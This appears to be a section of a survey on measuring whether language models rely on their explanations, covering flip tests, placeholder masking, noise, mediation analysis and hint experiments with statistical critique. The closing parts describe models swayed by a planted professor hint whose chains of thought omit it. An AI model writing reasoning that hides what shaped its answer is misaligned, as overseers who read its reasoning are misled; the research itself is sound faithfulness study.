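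An answer can also stay the same because reversing the explanation didn't turn it into support for another answer. In one Winogrande question, the speaker used a GPS and a map to find the way home, and got lost when one of them "got turned upside down". T5-11B wrote two explanations for it. The first was that the GPS is right-side-up while the map is upside down, and its reverse clearly supports the GPS as the answer. The second was that the GPS can tell the speaker where they are but the map can't, which has little bearing on which object was upside down, whether reversed or not. Reversing the second explanation therefore gives the model no reason to change its answer, however closely it follows the text.

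Paranjape and colleagues checked for this by asking crowd workers to assume that each flipped explanation was true and judge whether it made the other answer more likely than before. The workers said it did for 66.9% of the Winogrande explanations and 59.4% of the PIQA explanations. For the rest, an unchanged answer is not evidence against reliance. Even where the workers said yes, the flipped explanation may have made the other answer more likely without making it the better choice.

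The share of clean reversals is probably lower across the whole dataset, because the sample consisted of up to 50 of the highest-scoring explanations from questions where adding T5-Large's explanations had corrected the model's answer. Three workers judged each item by majority vote, but their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

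### Counting the answers that change

Another weakness of the total drop in accuracy as a measure of reliance is that it is a net figure, like the gain from adding explanations. Some explanations evidently favour the wrong candidate, and reversing one of those can correct an answer. If reversing the explanations for N two-option questions makes b right answers wrong and c wrong answers right, accuracy drops by (b − c)/N, but the share of answers changed is (b + c)/N.

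The published accuracies give only the net drop, not how many answers changed. On Winogrande, the zero-shot model's accuracy fell by 2.7 points, so anywhere from 2.7% to 82.1% of its answers could have changed. The upper limit assumes that every wrong answer became right and that enough right answers became wrong to still produce the drop. For the fine-tuned model, the range is 3.5% to 44.3%. The accuracies therefore don't show which model relied more on its explanations.

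Adding one assumption even reverses the ranking suggested by the drop in points. If the reversal changes right and wrong answers at the same rate f, and A is the original accuracy in percent, then

drop in points = f · (2A − 100)

because the corrected answers offset some of the spoiled ones. The estimated share of changed answers on Winogrande is then 13% without fine-tuning and 6% with it. On PIQA it is 8% and 4%. By this estimate, Paranjape and colleagues were right that fine-tuned models rely less on the contrast, on both datasets. Counting the changed answers directly would make the assumption about f unnecessary.

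In a later study by Zahraei and colleagues, the smallest gap between summaries of the two kinds of document was 3.8 points. In that comparison, the model reported one document faithfully and the other unfaithfully in 105 pairs, 70 in the expected direction and 35 in the opposite one. The study used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with matching outcomes and checks whether the rest fall in one direction more often than chance would explain.

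Opposite changes on individual questions can cancel almost completely in a model's overall accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found this in compressed models, where similar numbers of answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed about the same. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words before each question. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, stayed the same to one decimal place. But its chance of answering correctly rose for some questions and fell for others, by an average of 4.3 percentage points.

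That last figure excludes variation from sampling. A model that samples its answers will sometimes answer the same question differently even when the input hasn't changed, so Zhang and colleagues used repeated answers without the added text to estimate how often this happens, then subtracted that rate. GPT2-XL's scores don't vary between runs, but Zhang and colleagues' result raises another problem for the flip test. Even meaningless text can change an answer, so some changes after a reversal may have nothing to do with the reversed meaning.

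A control edit would help, and the misprinted snack sentence is a good one. "Raisins are sweet while peanuts are salty" reorders the original's clauses but keeps its words and meaning. If reordering the clauses changed 5% of answers and reversing the contrast changed 15%, the 10-point difference would estimate reliance on the contrast better than the full 15%.

*VisualTrust* (2026) uses a similar control for questions about videos. It overlays an accurate claim on the video, then makes the claim misleading with a single edit, so that it supports a particular wrong answer. Among the questions a model answers correctly without any claim, the paper compares how often the model switches to that wrong answer when the claim is misleading with how often it does so when the claim is accurate. Counting only switches to that answer excludes changes unrelated to what the misleading claim supports.

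### Explanations written to confirm or contradict the answer

*Explanations explained* (Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to newer models, which wrote separate explanations for and against the correct answer. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each served as explainer and as task model, in all nine pairings. Two of the four tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in English (e-SNLI) and in Italian (e-RTE-3-it). The other two were StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and e-CARE, in which the model judges whether one event caused another. The researchers used the first 800 test examples from each dataset.

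The explainer received the correct label and had about three sentences either to explain why it was right or to convince the reader that it was wrong. The researchers replaced the label and closely related words with "XXX", then gave the explanation to the task model as a hint. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three task models.

| Explanation | e-SNLI | StrategyQA | e-CARE | e-RTE-3-it |
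|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 57 | 50 | 47 |
| Human-written | 61 | 64 | 59 | 50 |
| Confirming, Llama | 64 | 69 | 75 | 66 |
| Confirming, Gemma | 83 | 65 | 68 | 58 |
| Confirming, DeepSeek | 95 | 85 | 89 | 67 |
| Contradicting, Llama | 42 | 53 | 52 | 34 |
| Contradicting, Gemma | 42 | 54 | 51 | 28 |
| Contradicting, DeepSeek | 60 | 49 | 61 | 20 |

For the same explainer, the gap between confirming and contradicting explanations is 11 to 47 points, far more than the 2.7 to 5.3 points that GPT2-XL lost on its two main datasets when explanations were reversed. But this comparison is much less controlled, because the paired explanations can differ in every sentence, whereas the flip test exchanges two names. The confirming explanations can also reveal the label. In one published e-CARE example, the hint concludes that Sentence 1 is "the XXX of Sentence 2" when the question is whether it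 is the cause. Masking the word does little to hide the answer, so label leakage probably accounts for some of the highest scores.

Contradicting explanations lowered average accuracy in eight of the twelve cases and raised it in four. The researchers read a sample of the contradicting explanations that had led to correct answers. In some, the explainer had refused to argue for the wrong label. In others, it had started with long general reasoning and reached the length limit before arguing against the label. This happened mostly with DeepSeek. Its contradicting explanations for e-SNLI, though meant to mislead, raised accuracy by ten points, presumably because many of them did not contradict anything.

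On e-CARE, contradicting explanations from Llama and Gemma barely changed accuracy, which was 52% and 51% respectively, compared with 50% without explanations. Average accuracy cannot show whether the task models ignored the explanations, rejected them, or changed their answers but gained about as many correct ones as they lost.

The Italian results are clearer evidence of influence, since 28% and 20% are below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. In one example, the text calls *Le Beau Serge* Claude Chabrol's first film, and the task is to decide whether it follows that he directed it. Gemma's contradicting explanation claims the text gives no information about who made the film. All three task models scored exactly 20% with DeepSeek's contradicting explanations and exactly 67% with its confirming ones, which is a strange coincidence for different networks.

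Apparent reliance also depends on whose explanations the task model receives. On all four tasks, DeepSeek's accuracy with human explanations was within one point of its accuracy with no explanations. With its own confirming explanations, its accuracy rose from 34% to 96% on e-SNLI and from 45% to 77% on StrategyQA. A researcher who tested it only with human explanations might have concluded that it ignored explanations.

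Zaninello and colleagues tested whether explanations were more effective when they added more of the relevant knowledge missing from the question. Their preferred measure was causal strength, which uses word representations trained on cause-and-effect text to estimate how strongly the explanation helps link the two input sentences. Its correlation with average accuracy was 0.68 on e-SNLI, 0.62 on StrategyQA, 0.54 on e-CARE and 0.90 on the Italian task. The correlations were only 0.18 to 0.36 for cosine similarity, which measures how close the explanation is in meaning to the input, and 0.17 to 0.53 for the probability that the explanation and the first sentence together imply the second.

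Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per table row, so it would need to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The printed causal strength correlation for e-SNLI, 0.68, may be an error, because recalculating it from the paper's tables gives about 0.88. The same recalculation reproduces the other three causal strength figures.

It is less certain that the measure captures added knowledge. An explanation that argues against a link between two sentences would tend to score low on causal strength whatever information it adds, so the correlation may partly reflect the difference between confirming and contradicting text. The researchers acknowledge that their measures do not separate new information from relevant information. On e-CARE, the human explanations had the highest causal strength, at 0.85, but accuracy with them was only 59%. Llama's confirming explanations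 scored 0.65, and accuracy with them was 75%.

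## Hiding or disturbing the input

Reversing an explanation leaves the question intact, so a model that already associates raisins with sweetness can keep answering from the question alone. Researchers have also tried hiding or disturbing parts of the question, so that the model has to rely more on the explanation.

### Replacing the options with placeholders

Paranjape and colleagues do this with an abstraction test, which hides what the two options are. The explainer reads the original snack question and writes "Peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet". The experimenter replaces the two snacks with placeholders, here X and Y, in both the question and the explanation. The task model reads that someone had a bag of X and Y and wanted a sweeter snack, and that X are salty while Y are sweet. It can work out that the answer is Y only by using the explanation. Unlike the explanation-only pipeline,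 this test keeps the rest of the question.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the fine-tuned task model, with T5-Large as the explainer.

| What the task model sees | Winogrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders, no information about the options | 63.2 | 54.6 |
| Placeholders, explanation written from the real options | 70.4 | 64.9 |
| Real options and explanation | 79.1 | 83.5 |

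On Winogrande, the explanations recover 7.2 points of the 15.9-point gap between the first and last rows, or about 45%. On PIQA, they recover 10.3 of 28.9 points, or about 36%.

It is unclear what the first row measures. The paper's main text describes a baseline that sees only the masked question, but the results label it "fully abstracted", which in the appendix means that the explainer also sees placeholders and writes an explanation anyway. For one question, the explainer wrote that X is smaller than Y, which can only be a guess. If the first row includes such guesses, the 7.2 points measure the benefit of letting the explainer see the real options, which is slightly different from the benefit of having an explanation.

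Both datasets offer two options, so guessing would score about 50%. The higher starting score on Winogrande suggests that some questions can be answered even with placeholders. In one of the paper's examples, geese prefer to nest in the fields rather than the forests because predators are more hidden in the ___. A reader who knows only that the geese prefer X to Y can still tell that the predators are more hidden in Y. PIQA options often differ only in the words that the test masks. A reader asked whether to exercise X or Y to get strong hamstrings can only guess, unless an explanation adds that hamstrings are in the Y.

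### Information available and information used

Paranjape and colleagues present the test as a check on both the quality of the explanations and the task model's reliance on them. It is much better suited to checking quality. Hiding the options leaves the explanation as the model's only source of facts about them. When the model can see the options, it can also use what it learned about peanuts and raisins in training, so it may no longer need the explanation.

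When nothing is hidden, T5-Large's explanations raise the fine-tuned model's accuracy by only 1.2 points on Winogrande and 3.4 on PIQA, compared with 7.2 and 10.3 points under masking. So when the model sees the options, it can get most of what the explanations supply without them. The comparison still doesn't show what the model uses, because an explanation can influence an answer that the model would have got right anyway.

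Suppose two task models have identical scores in all three rows of the table. One ignores the explanation whenever it recognises the options, while the other uses the explanation to decide close cases. The abstraction test cannot distinguish them, but reversing the explanation while keeping the options visible could.

Masking may also change how the model works. A model fine-tuned on text with placeholders has to learn to find facts in the explanation, while one fine-tuned on ordinary text needs the explanation less. If placeholders appear only at test time, the model's accuracy may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because facts are missing.

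Paranjape and colleagues conclude only that the explanations contain relevant knowledge, "even if the full model does not always use the explanations". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a related problem with texts meant to describe a model's internal state. The training objective rewards texts from which the state can be reconstructed, but does not require them to be accurate. A text can therefore contain enough information for a task without describing the model accurately.

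### Removing the question

Wiegreffe and colleagues went further by removing the question entirely from some models' input. They fine-tuned separate copies of T5-Base (220 million parameters) on the question, the human-written explanation, or both. On CoS-E, the explanation-only model also saw the answer choices (three in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11). The table gives accuracy in percent.

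| Dataset | Question only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.0 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 69.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 61.8 | 68.6 | 80.8 |

The explanation alone is more useful than the question alone on every dataset. This is less surprising given that people wrote the explanations to support a known answer.

These figures also show how often a correct answer doesn't indicate which source the model used. On e-SNLI, the question-only model is wrong about 9% of the time and the explanation-only model about 2%, so both must be right on at least 88% of the examples. On those examples, a model trained on either source alone answers correctly, so a correct answer from the model given both is no evidence of which one it used. The corresponding minimum is 54% for CoS-E 1.0 and 30% for CoS-E 1.11.

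A wrong answer from the explanation-only model is also hard to interpret, because removing the question changes the task, as the hamburger example showed. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives the example explanation "A woman is not a person", which Wiegreffe and colleagues repeat. This explanation could support either entailment or contradiction, depending on the two sentences it refers to, so a model that picks the wrong label may still have interpreted it correctly.

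Such cases must be rare in e-SNLI, since explanations alone are enough for 97.7% accuracy. The explanations are self-contained by design, and they are also formulaic. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) cites a list of templates that covers 97.4% of the explanations in the training set. For example, "X is the same as Y" is a template for entailment. A model can learn to associate that wording with the label without checking whether X is the same as Y, so some of the high accuracy may come from label leakage.

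Explanations written by a model are less informative. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the explanation-only model text from an explainer that had never seen the answers, accuracy fell to 89.1% on e-SNLI, 53.5% on CoS-E 1.0 and 45.5% on CoS-E 1.11. Explanations from a joint model, which writes an answer along with the explanation, did better, at 90.5%, 62.0% and 53.2%. But on all three datasets, accuracy was higher with the question alone.

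Wiegreffe and colleagues also report figures that measure reliance more directly, although they use them to score the quality of explanations. They gave the same machine-written explanations to the model trained on both sources, with the question visible. Its accuracy on CoS-E 1.0, calculated from their quality scores, was 57.1%, compared with 90.4% with human explanations. Only the explanations differed, so changing them must have changed at least 33% of the model's answers. The equivalent minimum is about 32% for CoS-E 1.11 and 9% for e-SNLI.

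On CoS-E 1.0, that 57.1% is 12 points below the score of the model that was given no explanations. The model with both sources evidently followed poor explanations on questions that a similar model could answer without them. This is evidence that the model used the explanations, which the explanation-only scores cannot provide. The result applies to a model trained on human explanations, which often contain the answer on CoS-E, so depending on them would have helped the model during training.

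### Rebuilding the question from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues replace the original question with a new one of the same type, built from the reasons in the model's explanation. They then check whether the model gives the same answer as before.

In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence describes people talking outside a building, and the second describes them having a chat before going in to work. The model predicted "neutral" and generated the explanation that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers then tested it on whether "They are having a chat" follows from "People are talking", it predicted "entailment", which contradicts its explanation.

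They could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI examples, because the method needs explanations that fit the templates and contain full sentences. Across four types of model, the answer changed in 7.7% to 9.7% of all test examples according to the results table, although the text gives a maximum of 14%. Dividing the table's figures by the share of examples rebuilt gives a rate of 17% to 24% among the rebuilt examples. In ComVE, the other dataset, the model has to pick which of two sentences contradicts common sense. The researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, and 22.7% to 40.3% of the answers changed.

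A changed answer suggests that the stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer, though the model may have changed its answer because the new question was shorter or oddly worded. If the answer stays the same, the reason was sufficient, but the model may have reached its original answer for a different reason, which is also a limit of the abstraction test.

### Adding noise to the input

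Wiegreffe and colleagues also proposed robustness equivalence, a test for joint models in which they add noise to the question and check whether the answer and the explanation deteriorate together. If the answer breaks down at a noise level that leaves the explanation intact, or the reverse, they conclude that the processes producing the two cannot be strongly connected.

A language model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The test adds random noise with mean zero and variance σ² to these numbers when the fine-tuned model is answering. To measure damage to the answers, the researchers count how many change and track the accuracy. For the explanations, they use two of the separate T5 models described above and compute

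explanation quality = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question only

where the explanation comes from the joint model under noise. The score falls when the noisy explanations become less helpful, and is negative when they do more harm than good.

On CoS-E 1.0, the joint model's accuracy fell most steeply as σ² rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Quality was also lowest at 20 on CoS-E 1.11, where most changes in answers came between 10 and 20. On e-SNLI, most answers changed between 15 and 30. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the answers and explanations are strongly associated on all three datasets.

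On the hamburger question, for example, the model answered "have fun" up to a variance of 15 and wrote that having fun was the aim, or something similar. At 20 it produced fragments of the question, at 30 it kept repeating "indigestion", and at 35 that word no longer appeared. This helps explain why explanation quality rises again after its lowest point, since a model can ignore complete nonsense more easily than text that points to a wrong answer.

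### Why joint degradation is weak evidence

If an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer, noise that disrupts this process should also affect the explanation. An explanation that stayed the same while the answer changed would be suspect, because it would fit at most one of the two answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore consider it a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness that the explanation and the answer degrade together under noise.

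The joint model writes its answer first, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. Both depend on the same noisy representation of the question, which is enough to make them fail together. The explanation also depends on the answer, so an answer corrupted by the noise may make the explanation worse. Both effects can occur even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model produced the answer.

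At high noise levels, the model also loses its general ability to write. It often omits the marker between answer and explanation, and the researchers then count the answer as wrong, so accuracy can fall below the level of guessing, to zero. Almost any second output would presumably fail at the same noise level. For example, a model trained to answer a question and then translate it into French would probably lose both abilities under heavy noise, even though the translation doesn't explain the answer.

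Stability at low noise can be equally uninformative. One CoS-E question asks what a computer might cause for someone using it to talk to their granddaughter. The correct answer was "happiness", but the model answered "stress" and explained that people use computers to communicate with a granddaughter. The answer stayed the same and the explanation barely changed up to a noise variance of 15, then both collapsed at 20. This is the pattern the test is meant to detect, but the explanation gives no reason for answering "stress".

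Wiegreffe and colleagues' second test, feature importance agreement, hides words instead of adding noise. They identify the 10% to 30% of input tokens that most affect the answer, mask them, retrain the model, and check whether the explanations degrade more than they do after masking random tokens. They also do the reverse, masking the tokens that most affect the explanation and checking the answers. The T5 models passed in both directions on all three datasets. This test is somewhat more specific than the noise test, but the tokens that matter for both the answer and the explanation may be the words that matter for any sensible response to the question.

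### Later uses and criticisms

*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) applied both tests to a system called RExC, which passed them on five tasks, two of which involved images. On e-SNLI, the answers and explanations both broke down at a noise variance of 25. RExC generates the explanation first, then predicts the answer from its internal representations of the explanation and the input, so the explanation can affect the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues' model, which predicts the answer first, also passed, so passing evidently doesn't show whether the explanation influences the answer.

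*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) suggests that the T5 models may have passed because the similarity thresholds were loose. It also objects that Wiegreffe and colleagues did not justify some of their design choices well or test alternatives. The noise results support the first complaint, because "the same noise level" means a similar region on two curves, with no numerical cut-off. The curves are also averages over a dataset, so they could fall together even if noise destroyed the answers to half the questions and the explanations for the other half.

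Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score on the measure of explanation quality can mean either that the explanation is poor or that it is a good explanation of a wrong answer. In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) propose three requirements for measures of consistency between explanations and answers, including robustness to differences in a model's accuracy. They found that existing measures failed at least one of the three.

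Parcalabescu and Frank object more broadly that tests comparing only outputs measure self-consistency, because a model could produce consistent answers and explanations through pathways that share no parameters. When they ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave widely different results. Their alternative, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It resembles feature importance agreement but needs no retraining, and they describe it as another measure of self-consistency.

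Siegel and colleagues reply that intervening on the input does reveal something about the model's reasoning, because it shows that the output depends on whatever the experimenter changed. This is a good defence of tests that insert a specific word and check whether the explanation reflects it. It is a much weaker defence of the noise test, because noise affects every token at once. On this argument, the noise test can show only that the answer and the explanation both depend on the question.

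Ambsdorf (2023), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, hid the input from the explainer instead. He used e-UG, a system in which one module answers questions about images and another explains the answers. In the standard version, the explanation module also receives the question and the predicted answer, so it can write a plausible explanation without using the answering module's internal features. Ambsdorf removed these extra inputs step by step and compared which parts of the input mattered for the answer with which parts mattered for the explanation. On e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI with images, the two matched more closely for the text but not for the images. On VQA-X, the other dataset, the match did not improve as expected for either the text or the images.

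## Separating the effect of the question from the effect of the explanation

The earlier tests changed either the explanation or the question. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) changed each in turn on the same examples to compare the two effects. They used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that bypasses it. For example, an exercise programme may lower blood pressure partly because people lose weight (the indirect effect) and partly in other ways (the direct effect). In their study, the question is the cause, the written reasoning is the mediator and the answer is the outcome.

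### Four combinations of question and reasoning

The method needs two questions with different answers, each with its own reasoning. In an example from StrategyQA, the original question (X₀) is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. GPT-4's reasoning (R₀) describes Poseidon as the Greek god of the sea and Vulcan as the Roman god of fire, which points to "no". The altered question (X₁) replaces Vulcan with Neptune. Its reasoning (R₁) describes Poseidon and Neptune as gods of the sea with similar roles, which points to "yes".

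Crossing the questions with the reasoning gives four cells. The first subscript of Y identifies the question and the second identifies the reasoning.

| | Reasoning about Vulcan (R₀) | Reasoning about Neptune (R₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan question (X₀) | Y₀₀: "no" | Y₀₁: "no" from the question, "yes" from the reasoning |
| Neptune question (X₁) | Y₁₀: "yes" from the question, "no" from the reasoning | Y₁₁: "yes" |

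Paul and colleagues then average two differences in accuracy over all the questions:

indirect effect = Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₀₁)

direct effect = Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₁₀)

Accuracy here has to mean agreement with the correct answer to the original question, even when the model sees the altered question. Otherwise a model that answered the Neptune question correctly would have a lower direct effect, even though Paul and colleagues interpret a high direct effect as a sign that the model attends to the question. The indirect effect is reliance as defined at the start, measured by accuracy.

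The two effects may not add up to the total effect of changing the question and reasoning together. Four hypothetical models, each answering only the Poseidon question, show why. A "no" scores 1 and a "yes" scores 0.

| Invented model | Y₀₀ | Y₀₁ | Y₁₀ | Y₁₁ | Indirect | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the question | no | no | yes | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the reasoning | no | yes | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
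| Says "yes" only if both favour it | no | no | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Says "yes" if either favours it | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model that says "yes" only when both sources favour it depends on the reasoning and the question, yet it scores zero on both effects. An exact division of the total is possible, but it needs the fourth cell:

Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₁₁) = [Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₀₁)] + [Acc(Y₀₁) − Acc(Y₁₁)]

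The last bracket is the direct effect measured with the altered reasoning in place. If the question and the reasoning interact, it differs from the direct effect that Paul and colleagues report. Their formulas leave out Y₁₁, which is needed to check for an interaction.

### Results for ChatGPT and GPT-4

The study covered 500 questions from StrategyQA, 300 from GSM8K and 175 from Causal Understanding. The researchers replaced the numbers in each GSM8K problem. For the other two sets, they had GPT-4 rewrite each question so that its answer changed, then discarded poor rewrites by hand. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and gave each model reasoning it had written itself. The table gives accuracy in percent and the effects in percentage points.

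| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal Understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causal Understanding | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On GSM8K, ChatGPT lost 56.3 of its 70.1 points when only the numbers in the reasoning were changed. It lost just 1.0 point when the question had new numbers and the reasoning kept the old ones, so it still gave the original answer nearly as often as before. It may have copied that answer from the reasoning, since the reasoning for a word problem usually includes the answer.

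Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4, by contrast, often judged the altered reasoning to be wrong and continued with correct steps of its own, which kept its indirect effect low. So a low indirect effect has the same ambiguity as an unchanged answer in the flip test. GPT-4 had evidently read the reasoning it rejected, and its answer may have depended on the new reasoning it wrote before answering.

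Paul and colleagues take GPT-4's larger indirect effect on StrategyQA as a sign that it reasons better over the written steps, but ChatGPT had much less accuracy to lose. StrategyQA questions have two possible answers, so we can reuse the estimate from the flip test, which assumes that right and wrong answers change at the same rate. By this estimate, altered reasoning flipped 40% of ChatGPT's answers and 46% of GPT-4's, while altered questions flipped 24% and 26%, so most of the apparent difference between the models disappears. That assumption is as uncertain here as it was for the flip test, but the raw effects are not comparable between models of such different accuracy either.

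Paul and colleagues also state that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received altered reasoning. This figure is probably the average of GPT-4's three indirect effects, which is 30.0. If so, the 30% is a net fall in accuracy, and the share of answers that changed could be higher.

### Results with GPT-4's reasoning

In a separate experiment, Paul and colleagues gave twelve models reasoning written by GPT-4, mainly because small models wrote poor reasoning of their own. This also kept the text the same for every model. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was larger than its direct effect with its own reasoning (15.3 against 9.1) but smaller with GPT-4's (2.6 against 13.6). Llama-2-70B's indirect effect, by contrast, rose from 12.1 with its own reasoning to 24.1 with GPT-4's. Researchers therefore have to state who wrote the reasoning when they report how much a model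 relies on it.

The paper suggests that training on human feedback may discourage models from following the text. The best evidence is from GSM8K, where Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had such training, had an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7, compared with 27.5 and 8.5 for the plain Llama-2-7B. But one pair of Llama models can't support a general claim about the training method, and Paul and colleagues class ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna-13B as trained on human feedback too. On the same problems, those models' indirect effects (57.8 and 45.1) were far larger than their direct effects (16.6 and 2.4).

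The indirect effect also seemed weaker on longer problems. For Llama-3-70B, it fell from 66.9 points on GSM8K problems with two steps to 37.5 on those with six and zero on those with seven. The model probably solved fewer of the long problems to begin with, so it would have had less accuracy to lose. The seven-step result also can't rest on many problems, since the sample had only 300 in total.

### What the mixed pairs measure

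The Poseidon example shows a problem with the mixed cells. Suppose a model sees the Vulcan question with the reasoning about Neptune. That reasoning contains nothing about Vulcan, so a reader who believed all of it would still need other knowledge to judge whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan. "No" is then the sensible answer, but it counts as a failure to follow the reasoning. When the Neptune question appears with the reasoning about Vulcan, the text contains nothing about Neptune, and a model that answers "yes" from memory adds to the direct effect. In both cells, the mismatch makes the model look less reliant on the text than it may be when the text and question belong together.

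Some of the altered texts don't support a different answer. One StrategyQA question asks whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without resting. The correct answer is yes, because the distance is about 7,670 km and the bird can cover 15,000 km. The altered text says that if the distance were more than 15,000 km, the bird could not make the flight. That is true and leaves the answer unchanged, but Paul and colleagues mark Llama-3-70B wrong for still answering yes. Human checkers also found errors in GPT-4's ordinary reasoning, judging it correct for 94% of the StrategyQA questions, 82% of GSM8K and 65% of Causal Understanding.

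A mismatched text may also be unfamiliar to the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a model might hardly ever produce an edited chain on its own, so its answer may change because the input is strange and not because the edited step mattered. They consider separating these two causes an open problem. Unfamiliarity would tend to inflate the effects, whereas a mismatch that the model detects lowers the indirect effect, so the net error could go either way.

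The percentages are net changes in accuracy under two particular edits, not probabilities of use. GPT-4's scores of 40.0 and 22.2 on StrategyQA do not mean that it used the reasoning on 40% of the questions and the question itself on 22%. Llama-2-7B-Chat even had an indirect effect of −2.3 on Causal Understanding, which is impossible for a frequency but can happen if altered reasoning corrects slightly more answers than it spoils. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not assess the model's real internal reasoning.

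### Hints that act through the chain

A smaller change to the question avoids most of the mismatch. Zaman and Srivastava left the question as it was and added a hint that pointed to an answer the model had not chosen. Both chains of thought, written with and without the hint, then concern the same question. They used three kinds of hint:

- a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer
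- metadata in the prompt that contains the answer
- black squares that mark the correct options in a few solved examples and the suggested option in the question itself

They measured the effects on p, the probability of the hinted answer. Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with the hint, while c and c_h are the chains that the model wrote for each:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

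indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The analysis measured the direct effect by adding the hint to the question while keeping the chain the model generated without it. It measured the indirect effect by leaving out the hint and giving the model the chain it had generated when the hint was present. The analysis used chains that did not mention the hint, so a positive indirect effect means that the hint changed the chain's content in a way that favoured the hinted answer.

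In one example, a model had to say whether you could transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, it wrote that the coin would sink or get stuck, and answered no. When told that a professor thought the answer was yes, it wrote that the flowing mercury would pull the coin along, and didn't mention the professor in its reasoning.

The main experiments tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on StrategyQA and two sets of science questions, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. With the professor hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was significantly above zero for every model on every dataset. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA, but smaller for Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. The direct effect was mostly larger with the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, while the indirect effect was mostly larger with the black squares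 hint.

The two Llama-3-8B results may rest on very little data. The model often produced empty or broken chains after a hint, so another test in the same paper could use only 16 of 150 chains for StrategyQA and 24 of 175 for OpenbookQA. The mediation analysis probably either used similarly few chains or included some with no reasoning in them.

Answer leakage is a bigger problem, because the published examples of hinted chains end by stating the hinted answer, as in "So, the answer is: A) Yes." If the researchers left those sentences in when they moved a chain to the plain question, the model could copy the hinted answer. The indirect effect would still be real, because the text would be changing the answer, but it would not show that the model had followed the argument about mercury. Deleting the concluding sentence from every chain would help to distinguish copying the answer from following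 the argument.

Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect in larger models too, for Llama-3.3-70B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA and for Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA. But with metadata hints, Qwen's indirect effect was negative on both datasets, meaning that its chains of thought lowered the probability of the hinted answer. The hints still changed 156 of 500 answers on OpenbookQA and 173 of 229 on StrategyQA, apparently through their direct effect.

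They also measured both effects on the combined probability of the other options. The indirect effect exceeded the direct one in more settings on this measure than it did for the hinted answer, and they conclude that a chain can work by making the other options less likely as well as by making the hinted one more likely. The two comparisons can differ only because some probability goes to text that isn't an answer option. If the options' probabilities always summed to one, any change in the hinted answer's probability would be matched by an equal and opposite change in the combined probability of the others. Part of this finding may therefore reflect how likely the model was to name any option at all.

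### Relying on a text and naming the cause

A model's answer can depend on its chain even when the chain doesn't mention what led the model to write it. Suppose the snack question comes with a note that a professor favours "peanuts", and the model writes that roasted peanuts are naturally sweet while raisins are rather tart. If the model then answers "peanuts" because of that sentence, it relies on its chain completely, but the chain doesn't mention the professor's opinion, without which the model would not have written the sentence. A chain may also mention the professor's opinion when the model would have followed the hint with or without a chain. Researchers call the mention of an influence in the text "verbalisation".

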